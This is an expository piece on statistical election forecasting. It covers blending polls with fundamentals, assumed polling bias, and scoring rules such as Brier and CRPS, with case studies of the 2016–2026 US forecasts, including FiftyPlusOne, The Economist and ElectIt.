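Unlike a convention bump, which fades, an error that most pollsters share can last the whole campaign. The Economist's model assumes that such errors average zero. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Han and colleagues changed that assumption for the 2016 campaign as it stood 14 days before the vote. They shifted the centre of the polling-error distribution in every state by 0.75 of its prior standard deviation. The shift represents a forecaster's belief that the whole industry is overstating one party.

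In the running example, 0.75 standard deviations is 1.5 points. Fourteen days before the election, the polls are still at 52.5%. If we assume they have a 1.5-point bias towards the Democrat, the estimated shared error rises from 0.9 to 1.9 points. Today's trend falls from 51.6% to 50.5%, and the forecast from 51.5% to 50.5%. The forecast moves by about 1 point instead of 1.5 because it also depends on the fundamentals forecast, which doesn't change.

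The full model behaved similarly. The polling-error term absorbed most of the discrepancy, the estimated trend shifted in response, and the terms for pollsters, interview modes and populations barely changed. But the size of the response varied by state, which created an unintended asymmetry between the parties. Han and colleagues trace this asymmetry to data-preparation choices that had seemed harmless.

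The assumed bias unavoidably shifts the forecast more in some states than in others. In the one-state formula, the shift is K times the bias, which comes to 0.98 points in a state with many polls and 0.76 in a state with a single 600-person poll. The logit scale adds to the difference, because the same step on that scale equals fewer points in a lopsided state.

The partisan part is harder to predict. If one party's states are more alike, the model's correlations could make them share a correction more fully than the other party's states do. A forecaster who applies the same correction everywhere should therefore check its effect in each state.

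### Three ways to reduce overshoot

The table applies three possible remedies to the running example at 60 days. The last column repeats the calculation with a fundamentals forecast of 52%, which agrees with the polls.

| Setting | Trend today | Forecast | Chance of winning | Chance of winning if fundamentals are 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.7% | 51.2% | 73% | 88% |
| Assume polls overstate the Democrat by 1.5 points | 50.6% | 50.4% | 57% | 77% |
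| Raise shared polling error from 2 to 3 points | 51.2% | 50.8% | 64% | 84% |
| Cut prior scale from 3 to 2 points | 51.3% | 50.6% | 65% | 92% |

**A non-zero polling bias** is one of the immediate changes that Han and colleagues suggest, and the only remedy in the table that moves the forecast by about as much when the sources agree as when they disagree. It requires the forecaster to know which way the polls will miss, which the record since 2008 makes difficult. Expecting the 2012 error to repeat would have moved the 2016 forecast further towards Clinton, and expecting the 2016 and 2020 errors to repeat would have moved the 2022 midterm forecasts towards the Republicans, although the polls did not overstate the Democrats that year. Han and colleagues also propose linking elections in the model instead of treating them as independent, which would let past errors shift the centre by an estimated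 amount.

A forecast can allow for a larger polling error shared across states without guessing its direction. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) discusses 538's final 2024 forecasts, which took this approach. 538 expected a polling error about as large as in 2020, and Trump beat his polls in half of its simulations while Harris beat hers in the other half. At the end of October, the polls were within 4 points in seven swing states. A repeat of the 2020 error would have given Trump all seven and 312 electoral votes, and a 4-point error the other way would have given Harris all seven and 319.

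Trump won all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes, an outcome the forecast had included as a possibility without having to predict it. But assuming a larger shared polling error makes the polls count for less even when they are right. In the running example, a 3-point shared error would give them a weight of only about 49% on Election Day, compared with 68% under the original setting. The fundamentals would then make up about half of the final forecast, however many polls there were.

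As the table shows, a tighter prior pulls the Election Day forecast back toward the fundamentals more than it pulls back today's trend, because it leaves more of the gap between the trend and the fundamentals to close before the vote. It also assumes an accuracy that few fundamentals forecasts have achieved, and it narrows the forecast's uncertainty when the polls and fundamentals agree.

The 2016 election shows the trade-off. By the one-state formula, a prior scale of 2 points for both the nation and Pennsylvania would have lowered Kremp's Pennsylvania forecast from 52.0% to 51.1%, closer to Clinton's actual 49.6%. It would also have lowered the national forecast from 50.6% to 50.2%, further from her actual 51.1%.

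## How blended forecasts have performed against results

A single election such as 2016 provides little evidence about the right prior, so forecasters score forecasts against results over a longer record of elections. The usual scoring rules measure different things and can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders.

### Ways to score a forecast

The simplest score is the average miss across states or elections. It ignores the stated uncertainty, so a lucky forecaster and a careful one can get the same score. Interval coverage, the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals, assesses only the uncertainty. A forecaster can capture every result with very wide intervals, so coverage means little unless the width is also known.

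The Brier score grades a probability of winning. If a candidate's true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can remove it. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so on average a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

It takes many elections for average Brier scores, where lower is better, to distinguish an accurate forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and one forecaster gives 80% while another gives 95%. When the favourite wins, they score 0.04 and 0.0025, so the overconfident forecaster looks better four times out of five. When the favourite loses, they score 0.64 and 0.90. The accurate forecaster's average advantage is only about 0.02 per election, which would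 take roughly 115 independent elections to reach two standard errors. For presidential elections, that is about 450 years.

Scoring the forecast vote share uses more information than scoring only the probability of winning. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast placed on the actual result. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the Brier score for the forecast probability that the share will fall below a value x, and integrates it over all x. The CRPS is measured in points of vote share, and for a forecast with no stated uncertainty it equals the absolute error.

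In September 2020, two blended forecasts differed on Biden's chance of winning, which The Economist put at 87% and FiveThirtyEight at 71%. Gelman and colleagues summarize The Economist's forecast as 54% of the two-party vote for Biden with a standard deviation of 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight's as 53% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Biden won with 52.3% of the two-party vote.

| Score | The Economist | FiveThirtyEight | Better |
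|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the miss | 1.7 points | 0.7 points | FiveThirtyEight |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | FiveThirtyEight |
| Density at the result (higher is better) | 0.139 | 0.129 | The Economist, barely |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.017 | 0.084 | The Economist |

The 95% intervals of both forecasts contained the result. Gelman and colleagues wrote before the vote that there was no easy way to choose between the two forecasts, and the result did not change that. The difference between them looks large under the Brier score only because that score is based on who won and ignores the vote share.

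### Why a few elections cannot pick the prior

Counting states instead of elections adds little evidence about a forecast's average error, because errors are correlated across states. If the errors in 50 equally weighted states have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 results provide about as much information about that average as two independent results would. Ten elections would then provide only about 20 independent observations.

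FiveThirtyEight once published a check of hundreds of thousands of its political forecasts, covering every race on every day. Events it had given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and events it had given an 80% chance happened 88% of the time. This suggests that its forecasts were too cautious, but Gelman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the forecasts cover only a handful of election years.

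FiftyPlusOne estimated the error of its 2026 model from about 100,000 past forecasts of individual seats, but drew the errors from a Student's t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of past election cycles, about ten. With ten degrees of freedom, a miss of more than three times the distribution's scale has a probability of about 1.3%, compared with 0.3% under a normal distribution.

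Gelman and colleagues propose testing a forecast over the whole campaign, not just its last day, by comparing how much it moves with how uncertain it was at the start. A fully Bayesian forecast should be a martingale, which means that nobody can predict the direction of its next change from what is already known. The squared daily changes in a probability, added up until the result is in, should therefore average p(1 − p), where p is the starting value. A forecast that starts at 50% should accumulate about 0.25. A sudden swing of 20 points adds 0.04, so ten such swings before the vote would suggest that the model was overreacting to polls. The test gives only one noisy total per campaign, and a forecast can pass it even if its centre is wrong.

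### What forecasters gain from looking sure or unsure

If results can't discipline the width of a forecast, other motives can influence it. Gelman and colleagues describe pressures in both directions.

Some readers want to know who will win, so they prefer a forecaster who names a winner to one who admits uncertainty. Sam Wang's polls-only method, which had been more confident than the fundamentals models in 2012, gave Clinton a 98% chance of winning in 2016. The cartoonist Scott Adams gave Trump a 98% chance of a landslide. Both were wrong, Adams because Trump lost the popular vote, but both kept their audiences.

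Forecasters also have incentives to be cautious. A bold miss may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a bold success helps it, and a forecaster whose 50% intervals contain the result 70% of the time will regularly appear to succeed. Gelman built a state-by-state forecast from economic data in 1992 but decided not to repeat it in later elections, partly because one unlucky year could have made him and his colleagues look foolish.

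A forecaster competing with many others may also narrow the interval to stand out, or stay near the consensus to avoid being wrong alone. In the running example, when polls and fundamentals agree, a prior scale of 1 point gives the leader a 99% chance and a scale of 6 points gives 85%. A forecaster can therefore look decisive or careful by changing one setting, and decades of results might not show that the choice was wrong. This is a reason to publish the model and explain its settings, though it doesn't show that any particular forecaster chose a setting for appearance.

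### Scoring models with and without the fundamentals

A more direct approach is to fit several versions of a model to the same data and compare them. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, developed a way to do this and used a US presidential election forecast as one of their examples. Stacking fits each candidate model, then measures the density p that model k gives to each data point i when the fit leaves that point out. It chooses weights w, which are positive and add up to one, to maximize

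Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ pₖ,₋ᵢ )

Ordinary stacking chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best log score, and uses the same weights everywhere. Yao and colleagues let the weights vary by state, because one model may be better in some states and another elsewhere. Weights estimated separately for each state would be very noisy where polls are scarce, so a second layer pulls each state's weights towards the national average and gives states with similar populations similar weights. The method is the same as ordinary stacking if the weights cannot vary between states, and it estimates each state's weights separately if they can vary without limit.

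Testing whether a fundamentals prior improves a forecast requires election results. Stacking weights election models by how well they predict other polls, so it can show which model tracks opinion best but not whether the fundamentals help. In the running example, the blended model puts support today at 51.7% and the shared polling error at 0.8 points, so it expects the next poll to show about 52.5%. A model with no fundamentals also expects 52.5%. Their Election Day forecasts are 51.2% and 52.5%, respectively, but held-out polls can't distinguish between them, however many there are. Even in a state with one 800-person poll, the blended model would expect the next poll to show 52.0% and the other model 52.5%, a difference much smaller than the sampling error.

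There are enough Senate results for Chen and colleagues to have chosen their model's settings to predict votes, knowing that it would predict individual polls less well. They built the model on elections from 1992 to 2016 and tested it on 2018. They also published a forecast before the 2020 vote, and report that it was more accurate than The Economist's Senate forecast and about as accurate as FiveThirtyEight's, ahead on some measures. The model had only four inputs: polls, a partisan index for the state, the candidate's party, and the candidate's experience in office. If these four can match FiveThirtyEight's much longer list, most of the extra variables were adding little.

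The comparison between stages comes closest to a test with and without fundamentals. But the second stage both adds the state's lean and the candidate's record and estimates how much weight to give the polls, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to either change alone. The first stage also used fundamentals, since its prior included the state's lean.

Fundamentals also predict Senate races less well than presidential races. Chen and colleagues cite West Virginia, where the Democrat Joe Manchin won over 60% of the vote in 2012 and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito won over 62% two years later. Hummel and Rothschild's model predicted the right winner in only 83% of Senate races, even in the elections used to fit it.

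FiftyPlusOne tested its polls, fundamentals and ratings models on past elections, using only the data available at the time, and gave more weight to the models that had been more precise. By Election Day in a typical cycle, the House forecast is about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings. Four months earlier, fundamentals get the most weight. Polls end up with a larger share in the Senate, where there are more of them. In its tests covering 2012 to 2024, the favourite lost in 83 of 2,129 forecasts.

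The 40% figure is evidence that fundamentals help in House races, but it doesn't carry over to presidential races, because most House districts never get a public poll and even a poor source of information helps there. The team also adjusted some weights by hand. For example, it raises the weight on the polls when a heavily polled race's polls disagree sharply with the other sources, partly because doing so improved the 2012 forecasts for Democrats in Republican states. This rule will therefore look good in any test that includes 2012.

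Silver publishes his congressional forecast in three versions: polls only, polls with fundamentals, and polls with fundamentals and expert ratings. In recent elections, adding the ratings has typically corrected one or two calls among about 500 races. For 2026 he raised the weight on fundamentals because voters split their tickets less and polls have been inaccurate in some years. He also trusts the fundamentals less in races where a simple version, based on the state's lean and the national mood, disagrees with a detailed one that includes fundraising, experience and scandals.

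### The presidential forecasts of 2020 and 2024

Blending could do little to improve The Economist's 2020 forecast. Around the start of September, the national polls and its fundamentals forecast both had Biden at about 54%. Both were about 1.7 points too high, so any weighted average of them was too. A small prior scale does the most damage when the two sources share an error like this.

A few weeks after its launch during the 2020 campaign, Gelman and colleagues' model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which they thought was too high even for a clear leader. They found some bugs and raised the correlations between states, and the chance fell to 98%. The earlier version had passed its tests on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections.

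Biden's 306 electoral votes fell inside the model's final 95% interval of 259 to 415, though well below its midpoint of 337. During the campaign, betting markets gave Biden only a 50–60% chance of winning, while the models gave him 70–90%. The models had better Brier scores than the markets. But bettors were right to suspect that the polls might be overstating Biden's support, and he won several decisive states by less than a point, so the result is weak evidence that 90% was a better forecast than 60%.

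In 2024 The Economist's final forecast gave Harris about a 56% chance, and Trump won. Its Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for calling the race even, but the difference means little because the forecast gave both candidates a substantial chance of winning. FiftyPlusOne makes a similar comparison for 538, whose model Morris ran that year. 538 gave Trump about a 30% chance of winning the popular vote, while the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi gave him about 25%. He won it, so 538 scored 0.49 and the markets 0.56, both worse than the 0.25 for an even forecast.

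The 2024 results also did not clearly support giving the fundamentals more weight. The state-level model by Enns and his co-authors came close to Harris's vote share, but Abramowitz's equation, which used much the same kind of evidence, put her narrowly ahead.

### The 2026 midterm forecasts

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) put them at 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats early the next morning, with counting unfinished. Two days after the vote, Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, counted 255 to 260 House seats as won or projected. He also listed the final chances that each forecaster and market had given the Democrats:

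| Forecaster or market | Chance of winning the House | Chance of winning the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | under 65% |

Every model favoured the party that won the House. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne gave the winning party the highest chances and had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.032 and 0.043. The Economist's near-even Senate forecast scored at most 0.23.

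Comparing these forecasts can't isolate what the fundamentals contributed, because nearly all the statistical models with public inputs use fundamentals. Rakich (2026), in *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*, reports that Split Ticket combines polls and fundamentals with data from its own national surveys. Decision Desk HQ's *2026 Forecast Methodology* also lists structural fundamentals as one of three classes of input. The models differ in many other ways, any of which could explain a 30-point gap between their Senate forecasts.

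Morris was evaluating his own model, and some of his tests are weaker than they look. He reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi at forecasting control of both chambers on all 95 days from August to Election Day. But because the Democrats won both, the better Brier score on any given day went to whichever forecaster gave them the higher chance. A constant forecast of 100% from May onward would have beaten everyone. The 95 daily comparisons therefore depend on only two election results, which were linked.

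The New York Times scored forecasts of individual races independently. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that for most of the campaign the markets "performed no better than election forecasts" and that they did better as Election Day neared, when forecasts and polls had become stale. According to Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, the newspaper ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole cycle. Individual races give more evidence than control of a chamber, but less than their number suggests, because polls can err in the same direction across races, as they did when they understated Democrats in 18 of 22 Senate races.

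### A right call with a large miss

FiftyPlusOne's August forecast had the right favourite in both chambers but underestimated the size of the Democrats' House win. Its launch post had Democrats winning the national House vote by 7 points, plus or minus 5, and taking 230 seats, with a range of 211 to 253. They won the vote by about 14 points and took more than 253 seats, so both results fell outside the forecast ranges.

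One assumption taken from past elections did hold up. The model expected the president's party to lose another 1.7 points between the end of July and November. Democrats led by about 6.5 points in Silver's average of national House polls in early August, and by 8.9 in RealClearPolitics' average on the day before the vote (Stanton, 2026, *Who will win the midterms?*). The two averages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest a shift of about 2 points. The remaining 5 points were polling error.

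The size of that final miss matters in judging the 98% forecast. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, notes that FiftyPlusOne and Harvard's ElectIt model both estimated that Democrats needed to win the popular vote by about 4 points to take half the seats. The polls had them ahead by 8.9, so Republicans needed a polling error of about 5 points in their favour. On election morning Morris gave the Democrats a 99% chance because "there has never been a House polling miss this large" (quoted in Political Wire, *The Final Forecasts*, 2026). The polls then underestimated the Democrats by about 5 points. An equally large error in the Republicans' favour would have left control of the House in doubt.

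A rough calculation shows how the ranking changes when forecasts are scored on the national lead instead of on who won the House. If every forecaster expected the Democrats to win the vote by 8.9 points and needed 4 for a majority, a 98% chance of a majority implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for the lead, and Decision Desk HQ's 84% implies about 4.9. The actual lead was 2.1 standard deviations from the centre of the narrower distribution and 1.0 from the centre of the wider one. The probability density at the actual lead was nearly three times as high under the wider distribution, although Decision Desk HQ's Brier score for the House, 0.026, was the worst of those Morris listed, against 0.0003 for FiftyPlusOne. The standard deviations are only indicative, because the real forecasts will not have had exactly this centre and they allow for errors in how votes turn into seats.

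If polling errors in 2026 were more likely to favour the Democrats, that was a reason to move the centre of the forecast, as in the polling-bias experiment by Han and colleagues, rather than a defence of the narrow range behind the 98%. For the Senate, Morris expected 54 Democratic seats if the polls missed as in the midterms of 2018 and 2022, and 50 if they missed as in recent presidential years. The first figure was closer to the result.

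The fundamentals could not have corrected these forecasts, partly because some models include the same polls in them. Silver's simple version adds a state's partisan lean to his poll-based estimate of the national mood. He puts Texas at about 11 points more Republican than the country. With his August estimate of a 7-point Democratic lead, the simple version has the Republican Ken Paxton winning the state by 4. With the actual national lead of about 14, it has the Democrat James Talarico winning by 3, and Talarico did win. The state's lean was informative, but the national estimate was too low. When the fundamentals also rely on polls, a polling error moves both in the same direction, and averaging them does not protect against it.

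### ElectIt's three forecasts

*ElectIt*, by Ebanks, Katz and King, made a cleaner comparison for all House seats and 35 Senate seats in 2026 by holding the model fixed and adding the polls one layer at a time. King and Gelman had asked in 1993 why polls vary so much when votes are predictable.

Their post-nomination forecast uses no campaign polls. A single model, fitted to every House and Senate election from 1946 to 2024, describes the Democratic share v in race i and year t as

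logit(vᵢₜ) = Xᵢₜβₜ + γ(Democrat) − γ(Republican) + ηₜ + ωᵢₜ

Here X contains predictors such as past results and incumbency, and their coefficients β can differ from year to year. Each γ is the personal effect of a candidate who has run for Congress before. η is a swing shared by all races in a year, including the usual penalty for the president's party. The last term, ω, is the error for a single race. It follows a t distribution, which allows for an occasional very large error, such as one caused by a scandal.

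The forecasters simulate many elections from this model. Their generic-ballot version gives more weight to the simulations that fit national polls asking which party people will support for the House, without changing any simulation. The all-polls version also adjusts each simulation. It moves the polled races towards their state or district polls, and moves the national swing by part of the gap that those polls have in common. Like the one-state formula, it treats part of the gap as a real shift and the rest as shared polling error.

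Comparing the first and second versions shows how much national polls add to history, and comparing the second and third shows how much local polls add. No other 2026 forecast in the table separates these sources as clearly, since even Silver's polls-only version uses partisan lean to estimate races without polls.

Fisher reports that on election day, with Democrats ahead by 8.8 points in the generic ballot, ElectIt forecast that they would win about 54.0% of the two-party vote. An 8.8-point lead is equivalent to at least 54.4%, so the forecast was slightly lower than the polls implied. Democrats won by 14 points, or about 57% of the two-party vote, so the downward adjustment made the forecast worse, but it accounted for only a small part of the 3-point miss. Recent history would also have made 57% hard to foresee, since Democrats won 54.4% in 2018, a very good year for them.

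Seat totals are a worse test of a forecasting model than vote shares. Fisher cites an August Washington Post estimate that Democrats would have 223 seats under the new district lines, instead of 235, if they won all the most competitive districts. They won 235 seats in 2018 with a national vote lead of 8.6 points, and 233 in 2006 with a lead of 5.9. A model could therefore predict the national vote correctly in 2026 but miss the seat total, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to how it combines polls and fundamentals.

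Ebanks and colleagues planned to evaluate the 2026 forecasts once every race was decided. They also score the three versions on earlier elections, using state and district polls going back to 1968, by the size of the error, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the number of races called wrong. That longer record is the better guide to what polls add to historical data, because almost every poll in 2026 erred in the same direction, which makes the year little more than one observation.
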